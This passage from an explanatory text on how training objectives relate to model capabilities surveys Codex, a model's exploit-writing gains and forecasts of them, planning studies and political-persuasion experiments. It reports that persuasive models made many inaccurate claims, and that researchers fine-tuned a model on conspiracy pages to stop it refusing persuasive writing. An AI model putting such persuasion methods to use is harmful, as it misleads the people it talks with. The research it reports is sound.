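For Codex-S, the researchers narrowed the training text further. Much of the Python on GitHub consists of configuration files, scripts and stored data, which have little to do with writing a function from a description. They collected about 10,000 problems from programming contests and interview practice sites and about 40,000 functions from open-source projects, and kept only those for which at least one of Codex's 100 attempts passed. Then they trained Codex to predict the solutions, and the score rose by nine percentage points.

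The researchers also changed which task the model learned by reordering much the same training material. Code on GitHub usually comes after its description, so Codex learned to write code from descriptions, and it was hard to get it to do the reverse. The researchers then put the solution first and the description last, and trained a model to predict the description. They graded 1,640 of the resulting model's descriptions by hand and judged 20.3 percent correct.

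Every model in the table used the same loss formula, and as with Chinchilla, the training data was a better guide to whether a model would write code. The researchers had expected that a GPT model trained on code could do well at programming, because GPT-3 had shown some early ability and public code was abundant. A loss that rewards predicting text also rewards predicting programs when the text is programs, and copying bugs when the prompt contains them. Codex can fairly be cited as evidence that a training objective is informative about capabilities, provided that the data is counted as part of the objective.

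Loss on Python code that the models had not seen in training fell by about 9 percent with each doubling of model size, as the earlier scaling laws would suggest. The share of problems solved also rose smoothly with size, without a jump like the one GPT-3 showed on three-digit addition. But researchers had the curve for code loss only after they had decided to train models on code.

HumanEval measures a small part of programming. Chen and colleagues wrote harder problems by chaining simple steps, such as converting a string to lowercase and then removing every third character. Each added step cut Codex's success rate by a factor of two or three, although a person who can program two such steps can usually program ten. On a separate set of contest problems, the 12-billion-parameter Codex solved 4.1 percent of the introductory ones in a single attempt and 0.02 percent of the hardest. The researchers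 thought a strong student who had just finished a first programming course would do better than Codex on problems like those in HumanEval.

### Exploits written by Claude Mythos Preview

Chen and colleagues also tested Codex on computer security. They found no case in which it discovered vulnerabilities, flaws in a program that an attacker could use, better or more efficiently than simple scanning tools that check code against fixed rules. They concluded that Codex did not materially lower the barrier to writing malicious software. However, they expected sufficiently capable models to excel at finding vulnerabilities that depend on context, which those tools miss.

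Five years later Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, and restricted it to selected partners because of its skill at this work. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the model found previously unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser and wrote working exploits for many of these flaws. They compared it with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two months earlier.

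One comparison used flaws in Firefox 147 that Mozilla, the web browser's developer, had since fixed. Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced one 181 times and got partial control of the program in 29 more attempts. In another comparison, Anthropic ran each model once on roughly 7,000 entry points, the places where outside data comes in, across about a thousand open-source projects. It graded the worst crash the model caused from tier 1, a basic crash, to tier 5, complete control over what the program does next. Opus 4.6 caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes in the lowest two tiers and one at tier 3. Mythos Preview caused 595 in the lowest two, a handful at tiers 3 and 4, and ten at tier 5, all in fully updated software.

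The ninetyfold rise in the Firefox success rate should be read with care. According to Anthropic's system card for the model, the test ran 250 trials, five for each of 50 groups of crashes, without the browser's sandbox, the layer that contains the damage when one part is broken. Nearly every success relied on the same two flaws. When the testers removed those, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models. In all, it used four distinct flaws, while Opus 4.6 used only one, and unreliably.

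Carlini and colleagues write that they "did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities." They attribute them to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, and note that the improvements that help a model repair a flaw also help it exploit one. Their statement describes what the developers were aiming for, and the training text could still have included material on exploits. When they asked Mythos Preview to exploit some publicly known flaws in Linux, it referred in a few cases to published walkthroughs. They therefore put more weight on new flaws, which no training text could have described.

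Mythos Preview is a less clean experiment than Codex because it differs from Opus 4.6 in many ways at once. With Codex, the researchers kept the loss, changed the training text and measured the difference. Mythos Preview's developers wanted it to be better at programming and at working alone for long periods. A reviewer who knew that would have had reason to ask about exploits, because writing one is a programming task that requires long, careful work.

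### Anthropic's tests before Mythos Preview

Anthropic had been tracking Claude's ability to exploit software before it announced Mythos Preview. In *Reverse engineering Claude's CVE-2026-2796 exploit*, published on 6 March 2026, a month before that announcement, Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues recall that Claude's success rate had doubled in six months on one security benchmark, Cybench, and in four months on another, CyberGym.

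In a companion post on its work with Mozilla, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks, 14 of them severe. Attempts to exploit such flaws cost about $4,000 and succeeded in the two cases already mentioned. Anthropic concluded that the model was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them, which gave defenders the advantage, but that this gap was unlikely to last very long given the rate of progress.

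The forecast was right. Within about a month, the advantage it described no longer held for Anthropic's newest model. Anthropic may have already seen some evidence of this when it made the forecast. Carlini and colleagues wrote on 7 April about what they had found "over the past month", so testing of Mythos Preview began around the time the March post appeared. Even so, Anthropic gave no date or number. Anyone who relied on the measured weakness of Opus 4.6 to plan defences for the rest of 2026 would have planned badly.

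*Firefox 147*, a transcription of the charts in the system card, reports that Opus 4.6 had at least partial success in 15.2 percent of trials and full success in 0.8 percent. For Mythos Preview, the figures are 84.0 and 72.4 percent. Counting only finished exploits would miss the partial progress Opus 4.6 made in about one trial in seven.

### The dispute over trend lines

General trends gave fair warning, according to *How good is Mythos?*, an analysis published about a month after the announcement. For each of several security benchmarks, it takes the best scores before Mythos Preview and fits a straight line over time to

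ln(s / (1 − s))

where s is the share of tasks solved. This transformation stretches the scale near zero and one, so that a score approaching its ceiling can still follow a straight line. The analysis then estimates how many months early Mythos Preview reached its score. Pooling the benchmarks gives a median of 0.75 months, with 2.6 months at the optimistic end. On CyberGym, where models must reproduce known flaws from a description, Mythos Preview's 83 percent fell almost exactly on the line.

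The same analysis covers a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute that simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The best attempt by Opus 4.6 had already reached step 28. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the model as a step up in a field where performance was already improving rapidly.

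The best evidence for the other side is Anthropic's own index, which combines the scores of about 300 models on hundreds of benchmarks into one measure of general capability. It uses a statistical method that places the ability of models and the difficulty of tests on a common scale. To look for acceleration, Anthropic split the history of its models into an earlier and a later period, fitted a line to each and divided the later slope by the earlier one. The ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on where it made the split. Extending the earlier line would have put a model this capable at a later date. The estimate is rough, because few of the benchmarks were hard enough to measure the new model precisely.

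*How good is Mythos?* estimates from Anthropic's chart that Mythos is five to seven months ahead of the company's earlier trend. With a public index that includes other developers' models, it estimates a lead of only one or two months. The two results are compatible if some of the jump was Anthropic gaining on its competitors, though the indices also use different benchmarks.

Anthropic attributes the bend to advances by its human researchers but keeps the details confidential. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a commentary on the next Claude model, points instead to Mythos Preview's greater size, because Opus 4.7 landed almost exactly on the old line. If size was the cause, someone who knew Anthropic's plans could have predicted a rise above the line, but outsiders working from past scores could not.

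Forecasts specific to security also underestimated progress. The AI Security Institute measures security tasks by the time a human expert needs, and estimates the length of task that the best models complete with 80 percent reliability. In November 2025 it calculated that this length was doubling every eight months, or growing 2.8 times a year. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time had fallen to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then significantly outperformed the faster trend. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that it remained unclear whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

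Much of the disagreement comes from what each side is forecasting. An index describes average progress over many tasks, and Mythos Preview was not very far from where an industry-wide average would have put it. Anthropic was worried about a narrower ability. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes two benchmarks that outside researchers completed after the April announcement. On ExploitBench, which uses 41 old flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code, Mythos Preview achieved full control on 21. No other model achieved it on any of them under the same conditions, though one did on two with its developer's private tools. On ExploitGym, which has 898 tasks, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 using the intended flaw, and Opus 4.6 on 15.

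Forecasters can't extrapolate a trend from scores that are all zero. *How good is Mythos?*, for example, can't fit a trend to completed runs of the network attack because no earlier model had completed one. So in March 2026, someone who had followed the trends carefully could have expected better exploits before long, but had no good basis for expecting 181 successes in 250 trials.

One narrower series did rise steadily. Cheng and colleagues have models attack smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency, in a simulation, and add up the money the models steal. For models before Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, that total doubled about every 1.1 months. It has since doubled about every 0.7 months, and Mythos Preview reached $35 million. The latest version of the test has only 12 contracts, so a few large ones can dominate the total. But the test measures completed exploits,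 and the total was rising quickly well before the Firefox results.

### Other models during 2026

Anthropic's lead on some of these tests was brief. *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (Schneier on Security, 2026) notes that by mid-May the AI Security Institute had found GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos, and OpenAI had already made GPT-5.5 generally available. The same post links to an analysis in which a smaller, cheaper model found flaws equally well when its users gave it more help, so weaker models that nobody had tested as thoroughly may already have had some of the ability. The Decoder reports that the institute regards the skill as a by-product of wider gains in autonomy, reasoning and coding, which matches Anthropic's account of its own model.

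Anthropic later released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for general use, has safeguards that block high-risk security work, while Claude Mythos 5, for a small group of trusted partners, lacks them. According to Anthropic's system card, Mythos 5.1, the successor to Mythos 5, did substantially better than Claude Opus 5 on ExploitBench, ExploitGym, the Firefox test and the open-source crash test.

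## Planning in path-finding puzzles, taxi routes and rhymes

Writing a long program requires early choices that make sense only because of later steps. Some critics argue that a language model cannot plan, since it writes one token at a time. A common argument is that errors accumulate. If a model has a 1 percent chance of error at each token, its chance of at least one error in 200 tokens is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 percent.

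Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, reply that such a model may still have learned good plans, and that other software could catch its errors and make it backtrack. They describe a more serious problem, in which training on the next-token loss never teaches the model to plan.

### A star-shaped graph

The task uses a graph, a set of numbered points (nodes) joined by one-way links. Several arms of equal length lead out from a start node, forming a star. The prompt lists the links in random order, then gives the start node and a goal node at the end of one arm. The model has to write the path from start to goal.

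One example is a star with two arms, one running from 7 to 3 to 9 to 4 and the other from 7 to 5 to 8 to 1. The prompt lists the six links in an order such as 8→1, 7→3, 9→4, 5→8, 3→9, 7→5, then gives 7 as the start and 1 as the goal. The correct answer is 7, 5, 8, 1.

This puzzle is easy to solve backwards from the goal. The only link into 1 comes from 8, and the only link into 8 comes from 5, which is next to the start. Working forwards is harder because two links leave 7, and you can't tell from either one where its arm ends.

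In training with teacher forcing, the model predicts each node given all the correct earlier nodes, even if it would have predicted different ones. To predict the node after 5, the model only has to find the link that begins with 5 and copy its other end, 8. It can find the node after 8, which is 1, the same way. The model can ignore the goal at both steps, and only the step from 7 to 5 requires planning.

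The model quickly learns the copying trick and then makes errors only on the first step. If it gives equal probability to 3 and 5 at that step, its loss is the same as when predicting a coin toss, even though the prompt fully determines the answer.

The loss still rewards getting the first step right, but gives little guidance on how to do it. The model has to chain several look-ups backwards from the goal, and one wrong look-up will probably make the final answer wrong. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that training then amounts to a blind search. With C candidate operations for each of l steps, there are Cˡ possible chains, so ten candidates and five steps give 100,000. The later nodes of the path could have served as hints about the individual look-ups, but the model has already learned to predict them by copying.

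### Accuracy under three kinds of training

For each shape of star, the researchers trained models on 200,000 graphs and tested them on new graphs of the same shape. The table gives the percentage of paths that the pretrained GPT-2 Large got entirely right. Path lengths include the start node.

| Arms | Nodes in path | Picking an arm at random | Normal training | Path written backwards | Earlier nodes hidden |
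|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 50 | 48.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 2 | 20 | 50 | 49.2 | 99.9 | 0.0 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 19.4 | 99.6 | 99.0 |
| 10 | 5 | 10 | 10.3 | 99.8 | 97.8 |
| 20 | 5 | 5 | 3.5 | 99.9 | 0.0 |

With normal training, the model did no better than choosing an arm at random. Two smaller models trained from scratch did no better. One of them, Mamba, has a different internal design from the GPT models, which suggests that the design did not cause the failure.

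To test their explanation, Bachmann and Nagarajan gave each trained model a first node from a randomly chosen arm and let it continue. On stars with up to ten arms, the models nearly always followed that arm to its end, whether or not it led to the goal. In another test, the researchers trained models on answers containing only the first node of the path. Accuracy with two arms was 50.2 percent, close to chance. The first step is therefore hard to learn even without the copying trick, as the explanation requires.

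Writing the path backwards solved the problem without changing the loss formula. Each node has only one link leading into it, so a model that starts at the goal can simply look up each next node. The last column shows results from a different training method, which replaced the correct earlier nodes with a meaningless filler token. The model could no longer copy and had to work out the whole path from the graph. GPT-2 Large learned the nodes nearest the goal first, but failed on the longest paths and the star with twenty arms. The models trained from scratch failed on nearly every graph.

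Other researchers have changed the data or the objective. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) keeps the usual training but adds hints about later nodes to the training text. A model trained this way solved two-armed stars with longer paths after writing its own hints. *The Factorization Curse* (2024) proposes training models to predict tokens in many orders, so that they must look both ahead and back. According to *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025), GPT-style models can represent a solution, but it was still unknown whether ordinary training could find one.

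The objective was informative here, because a reviewer with the loss formula and one training example could have worked out the copying trick on paper. The task also casts doubt on Cao and Vempala's assumption that training finds the lowest available loss.

Bachmann and Nagarajan did not test whether the result extends to very large models, and they accept that a model with earlier practice at path-finding might solve the task. They also conjecture, but did not test, that a model trained on novels would have a similar problem with plot twists. It would learn to predict a resolution from the events before it without learning to prepare for one.

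### Rhyme words in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Rhyming verse poses a small version of the novelist's problem. The second line of a couplet has to make sense and end in a word that rhymes with the first line. A model could write the line without planning and look for a rhyme only when it reaches the last word, or it could pick the rhyme first and write towards it.

In 2025 Anthropic published a study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhymes. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers broke down its internal activity into features, which are patterns that tend to appear with a recognisable idea such as a word or a sound. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. The researchers had expected the model to improvise.

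A feature can be active without affecting the output, so the researchers also tested the effect of changing the features. At the line break, they suppressed the features for the planned words and added a feature for "green", taken from another poem. This changed which word the model was likely to end on, while the same change at other tokens had no effect. They then added the feature for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the corresponding word in 70 percent of cases.

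The planned word also influenced the words leading up to it. The "rabbit" features made the word "like" more probable, which set up the comparison with a starving rabbit. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model chose wording that suited "habit" instead. This is better evidence of planning than the final word alone, because a model could choose a rhyme in advance without using it to shape the line.

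The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their tools may have missed such features in the other poems, or the model may not always plan. Claude 3.5 Haiku had been through post-training, so the study cannot show that next-token prediction alone produced the planning.

### Tests of rhyme planning in open models

Several groups have looked for the same behaviour in models that anyone can download. *What's the plan?* (2026) distinguishes forward planning, in which a model forms a target rhyme, from backward planning, in which the target shapes the words before it. It reports evidence of planning in 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

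Planning seems to depend on model size. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes experiments on Alibaba's Qwen3 models in which researchers replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line. In models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, the new rhyme appeared about 40 percent of the time, while the models normally rhyme correctly about 60 percent of the time. Evidence of backward planning was weaker, because the models were equally likely to produce the new rhyme whether the middle of the line came from the altered model or the original one.

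*Where's the Plan?* (2026) uses probes, small classifiers that researchers train to read a particular fact from a model's internal activity. Probes at the line break read information about the coming rhyme well in larger models, but not in smaller Qwen, Gemma and Llama models. A successful probe shows only that the information is present, so it is weaker evidence than an intervention.

*Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) reports finding no plan at the line break in open models. When the researchers added a word's feature throughout the writing of a line, the word opened the line in 1,540 of the 1,545 lines where it appeared, and the intervention never changed the rhyme. The method looks for features that directly produce a rhyme word, so it could miss a plan stored in another form. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that Anthropic's finding in Claude 3.5 Haiku holds for other models.

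### Taxi routes through Manhattan

A model can also choose good next steps without reliably representing where they lead. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested this with taxi rides in Manhattan. Each training sequence gave an origin, a destination and the turns between them as compass directions. The training data did not include the map, which has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street.

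The researchers prepared three sets of routes between real pick-up and drop-off areas of the city. One contained the shortest routes, another contained routes that would be shortest if street lengths were slightly altered, as if by traffic, and the third contained random walks. All the models learned by next-token prediction, and nearly 100 percent of their preferred next turns were legal. The model trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97 percent of new trips.

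A high rate of legal moves can be misleading, as Vafa and colleagues show with a variant of Connect 4. Players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the board is full. A program that picks a column at random, without using any information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions because columns are seldom full.

They therefore devised two stricter tests. For compression, they took two routes that reached the same intersection and had the same destination, and checked whether the model allowed the same continuations after both. For distinction, they took routes that ended in different situations and checked whether the model identified continuations that were legal after only one of the routes. They also tested detours by sometimes replacing the model's chosen turn with a random legal one. The table gives the scores in percent, with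 recall as the measure of distinction.

| Training routes | Compression | Distinction | Valid trips, no detours | Detour at 10% of turns | Detour at 75% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 10 | 20 | 99 | 8 | 0 |
| Shortest, altered lengths | 5 | 24 | 96 | 3 | 0 |
| Random walks | 50 | 100 | 99 | 100 | 74 |

Detours at 1 percent of turns cut the first model's success from 99 to 69 percent. The researchers also tried to draw the map implied by each model's routes. Even the random-walk model's map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. When they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the model's errors, the resulting map was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the model's map was incoherent.

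That conclusion now looks wrong for the random-walk model. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined its internal activity and found a nearly complete map. For 99.6 percent of intersections, they could detect the taxi's presence with at least 90 percent accuracy. They then edited the model's internal record of the taxi's position. In 93 percent of 200 test cases, the model's next turn was the one that led to the goal from the false position. Edits using random intersections succeeded in only 8 percent.

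The model made illegal turns because it lost track of its position, mostly late in a ride when the goal was still far away. Such situations made up 0.1 percent of its training data but 5.4 percent of the positions in one of the tests. Strengthening the internal signal for the correct position raised success on a severe detour test from 63.1 to 71.9 percent. Vafa and colleagues had correctly found that the model was unreliable, but it was impossible to tell from its outputs whether its map was wrong or it was using the map badly.

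The new analysis supports the original finding for models trained on shortest routes. Beckmann and colleagues compared the random-walk model with one of the same size, trained with the same loss on the routes with altered lengths. In the second model, they could read the position reliably for only 17.1 percent of intersections. They recovered 12.2 percent of its street connections, compared with 89.2 percent for the random-walk model.

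### The Othello board

The best-known evidence that next-token training can produce an internal representation of the world comes from the board game Othello. Two players place discs on a 64-square board, and each move flips the opponent's discs trapped between the new disc and another of the player's own. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small GPT model on 20 million games of random legal moves. The training data contained only the names of the squares played, not the board or the rules.

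The move the model ranked most likely was illegal only 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before training. Memorization could not explain this, because the model still made illegal moves only 0.02 percent of the time when the researchers retrained it without the quarter of games that began with one of the four possible opening moves.

Li and colleagues then used probes to read from the model's internal activity whether each square was empty, black or white. The best probe had an error rate of 1.7 percent, while probes of an untrained model had error rates above 25 percent. They also altered the internal activity so that the probe's output changed to a different colour for one disc. The model's predictions changed to moves legal on the altered board, so the model was using the information that the probe read.

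Their probes needed an extra layer of calculation to work well. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that a simple weighted sum was enough if the probe classified discs as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white. This probe reached 99.6 percent accuracy per square. They could also change a disc's owner in the model's internal representation of the board by adding one set of numbers to the model's activity. Judged against the altered board, the predicted moves contained an average of 2.7 errors without the edit and 0.1 with it.

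Later work has confirmed and qualified the result. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, found that seven different language models also learned the board's layout. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) points out that a probe could guess much of the board just from which squares each player has used. After allowing for this, it finds the strongest support for an internal board when probes label pieces "mine" and "yours". Nanda and colleagues found that late in a game their model often worked out the legal moves before the full board, so it must also have a quicker way to find legal moves.

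Success depended on the training games. Li and colleagues trained a second model of the same design on championship games, and 5.17 percent of its preferred moves were illegal. Vafa and colleagues applied their stricter tests to both models. The model trained on random games did well and played almost perfectly when forced to change moves, while the championship model failed immediately.

### Planetary orbits

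In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model that predicts orbits learns the law of gravity. They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a model with 109 million parameters on the planets' positions, written as tokens. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 percent of the variation in position.

By Newton's law, the force between a planet and its sun is

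F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The researchers trained the model further on examples of the force, then used software to search for a formula that matched its predictions. For one sample of solar systems, the best match made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which does not depend on distance at all. Four other samples gave four other formulas. When the researchers trained a predictor on the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law.

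They also retrained an Othello model to report the board. It often got discs wrong, but the legal moves on its mistaken board frequently matched those on the real one. Next-token training had taught it enough about the board to choose legal moves, though not always enough to reconstruct the position. These errors are compatible with the high probe scores, because a probe that is right about 99.6 percent of squares would get all 64 right only about 77 percent of the time if its errors were independent.

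In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of the failure on orbits. The earlier model represented each coordinate with 7,000 bins, each with its own token. At the start of training, the tokens for neighbouring bins were no more related than any others. The model never fully learned which positions were close together, so it lacked the accurate distances needed to calculate the force.

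They then trained models on the coordinates, using a squared-error loss in place of the next-token loss. A model given the last 100 positions learned the shape of the ellipse, as Johannes Kepler had described it before Newton. Its internal activity encoded the ellipse's size and orientation almost perfectly, but the force only roughly. A model given only the last two positions did the reverse, because two positions are enough to calculate the next one from the force but not enough to fit an ellipse well. The model that fitted ellipses predicted more accurately, so a reviewer judging by the loss alone would have preferred the model that had not learned Newton's law.

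### Why the same loss gave different results

Most of these models minimised the same loss, and much of the difference between them came from what their data required them to learn. In Othello games made of random moves, every legal move is equally likely, so a model can match the probabilities only by working out which moves are legal, which depends on the whole board. Expert players choose only a few of the legal moves, and a model trained on their games may predict many of their choices by recognising familiar sequences. Similarly, a set of shortest routes contains no examples of a taxi recovering from a wrong turn.

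The random data sets were also much larger. Li and colleagues had about 140,000 championship games and 20 million random ones, and the random walks contained almost three times as many tokens as the next largest set of taxi routes. These comparisons therefore do not separate the effect of variety from that of volume.

For a model to learn to plan, the loss also has to reward partial progress. On the star graph, a model that gets some of the backward look-ups right still picks the wrong arm about as often as before. In rhyming verse, even a rough idea of the last word can help a model predict several words before it, because the poet chose those words to lead up to the rhyme. This may be why larger models learn some planning in verse, while GPT-2 Large learned none from 200,000 star graphs.

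A reviewer could have anticipated some of these results by reading a sample of the training data in the order the model reads it. The reviewer would have seen that the star-graph answers allow copying and that the shortest-route data contain no detours. But researchers had to test the random-walk model on long and disrupted trips, and then examine its internals, to discover that it had learned an almost complete map and then lost track of its position on it.

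## Persuasion in political conversations

To find out whether a model can persuade, researchers have to recruit people and let the model talk to them. In the planning experiments, software could check each answer against a graph, a map or a board. Persuasion is a change in someone's opinion, and a text seldom records whether it changed its reader's mind. The next-token loss is computed the same way for a speech that won an election as for one that lost.

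In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied political persuasion by 19 language models on 707 political issues, with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom as participants.

### How the experiments measured persuasion

The researchers ran three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025, using Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with statements about one randomly chosen issue. They then exchanged messages with a model instructed to argue for a particular position, and rated the same statements again. Participants could stop after two turns and still be paid, but conversations lasted seven turns and nine minutes on average.

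A control group had no persuasive conversation. A model's effect is the difference between its group's average final rating and the control group's, counted as positive in the direction the model argued for. An effect of 10 points means that the average opinion moved by a tenth of the scale, not that one person in ten changed sides.

Talking to a model changed opinions more than reading a 200-word message written by the same model. The difference was 2.9 points for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 3.6 for its GPT-4.5.

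The table shows how much changes to the model or its instructions added to the effect. The last column gives a 95 percent interval or, where the paper reports none, a p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if the change did nothing.

| Change | Added effect, in points | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the pretraining compute, all models | 1.59 | 1.07 to 2.13 |
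| The same, models with identical chat training | 1.83 | 1.42 to 2.25 |
| The same, models with their developers' own post-training | 0.32 | −1.18 to 1.85 |
| Imitating persuasive conversations, open models | 0.26 | p = 0.23 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model, open models | 2.32 | p < 0.001 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model, developers' models | 0.63 | p = 0.003 |
| Prompt asking for facts and evidence | 2.29 | 1.84 to 2.75 |
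| Giving the model personal information about the participant | 0.43 | 0.22 to 0.64 |

The second row is the best evidence about pretraining. The researchers fine-tuned open models of many sizes on the same 100,000 general conversations, which had no persuasive purpose. The larger models still persuaded people more, so the difference probably came from pretraining.

Among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways, size was a poor guide to persuasiveness. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o had an effect of 11.8 points, while GPT-4.5, probably a much larger model, had an effect of 10.5. In a direct comparison, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two were thought to be the same size. Extending the trend for all models predicts a slightly smaller gain, 3.2 points, from a hundredfold increase in compute.

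### A reward model that picks replies

Hackenburg and colleagues tried two ways of training models to persuade. In the simpler one, they trained open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. This produced a small gain in persuasiveness that could easily be due to chance.

For the other, they trained a copy of GPT-4o, called the reward model, on 56,283 conversations to predict from the conversation so far how much the participant's opinion would change. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the participant saw only the one the reward model scored highest.

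This method did not change the persuading model's parameters. The model could already write every reply, so the reward model was drawing out an existing ability, much as repeated sampling does with mathematics problems. The method raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to about 9, which matched the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. By the trend in the table's second row, an equal gain from pretraining would take about 50 times the compute. Someone who tested the small model with one reply per turn would have badly underestimated how persuasive a determined user could make it.

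The reward model added less to the companies' own models. The researchers suggest this is because these models write more consistent replies, so the replies to choose from differ less.

### Factual claims and accuracy

The prompts gave the models different strategies. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence worked best, with an average effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the prompt only asked it to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to the participant's moral values did worse than this basic prompt, as did deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out the other person's views before arguing.

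GPT-4o then counted the checkable claims in about 91,000 conversations. Across the prompts, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. Differences in the number of claims explained 44 percent of the variation in effects across all conditions, and 75 percent among the companies' models.

The number of claims cannot be the whole explanation. The reward model added only 1.15 claims per conversation to the open models. At 0.30 points each, those would account for about 0.35 of the 2.32 points it added. The prompts may also have changed the replies in other ways.

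*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a later study by several of the same researchers, tested the explanation more directly. The models beat elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points. When the researchers made the models write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, the number of claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the models did no better than debaters who had practised against them. Shorter messages differ in more than the number of claims, but participants' ratings of the arguments and of how much they had learned fell much more than their ratings of how well the model understood them.

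Telling a model to use facts does not make every model more persuasive. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) gave the same information prompt to newer models and found no overall benefit. For GPT-4.1, the prompt reduced the gain in support for the model's position from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points. Their experiments, with 19,145 people, also compared models with campaign advertising. On college tuition for illegal immigrants, conversations with models raised support by 20.3 percentage points, while a short video raised it by 13.5.

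When the models made more claims, they often made more false ones. In the 2025 experiments, a version of GPT-4o with web search rated 81 percent of all claims as accurate, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 62 percent of claims from the March 2025 version of GPT-4o as accurate with the information prompt, and 78 percent with the other prompts. In the open models, the reward model lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. In the 500 conversations that the researchers identified as likely to be the most persuasive, opinions moved by 15.9 points and nearly 30 percent of the claims were inaccurate.

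False claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told the largest Llama model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The models probably became less accurate because they made more claims and got some of them wrong. In the 2026 experiments, participants' suspicions that their partner had lied were almost unrelated to how many of its claims were false.

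### What the objectives would have told a reviewer

The pretraining objective makes no reference to a reader or to changing opinions. A reviewer who knew that the training text included speeches, editorials and online arguments could have guessed that the model would write arguments. But the reviewer could not have learned from the loss or the data that a nine-minute conversation could move opinions by 10 points, or that evidence would work better than moral appeals.

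The aim of persuasion training is explicit, so a reviewer knows what to test, but knowing the aim is less help in predicting the result. Imitating successful persuaders and choosing replies by their predicted effect are both meant to persuade, but only the second clearly worked in the 2025 experiments.

Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, found that training a model to imitate persuasive arguments made its writing more persuasive. In their study, 835 people in the United States read texts on ten issues, most written by versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The researchers first trained the model on web pages about conspiracy theories, because it otherwise still refused some requests to write persuasively. Further training on persuasive arguments then increased the change in readers' attitudes by 0.30 standard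 deviations.

The next stage aimed at persuasion even more directly. It used pairs of arguments for the same claim, one of which had moved earlier readers more than the other, and minimised the average of

(ln[π(w)/π₀(w)] − ln[π(l)/π₀(l)] − 1/(2τ))²

Here w is the more persuasive argument and l the less persuasive one. The model in training gives them probabilities π, the model from the previous stage gave them π₀, and τ is a constant. Minimising this expression makes w more likely relative to l, up to a fixed margin. The added effect was 0.03 standard deviations, indistinguishable from zero. The study used written texts rather than conversations, and texts by GPT-4 did no better than neutral ones, so its results may not carry over to chatbots. Still, ranking the training methods by how explicitly their objectives target persuasion would have wrongly predicted their effects in this study.

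The objectives also didn't reliably predict accuracy. Hackenburg and colleagues' reward model scored replies only on how much they would change opinions, so a reviewer could have seen that it did not reward telling the truth. The researchers also chose the conversations for imitation because they were persuasive, yet training on them raised the share of accurate claims by 4.9 percentage points.

The 3.5-point difference between the versions of GPT-4o came from post-training that outsiders could not inspect. They could only measure the result.

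### Lasting effects and ordinary use

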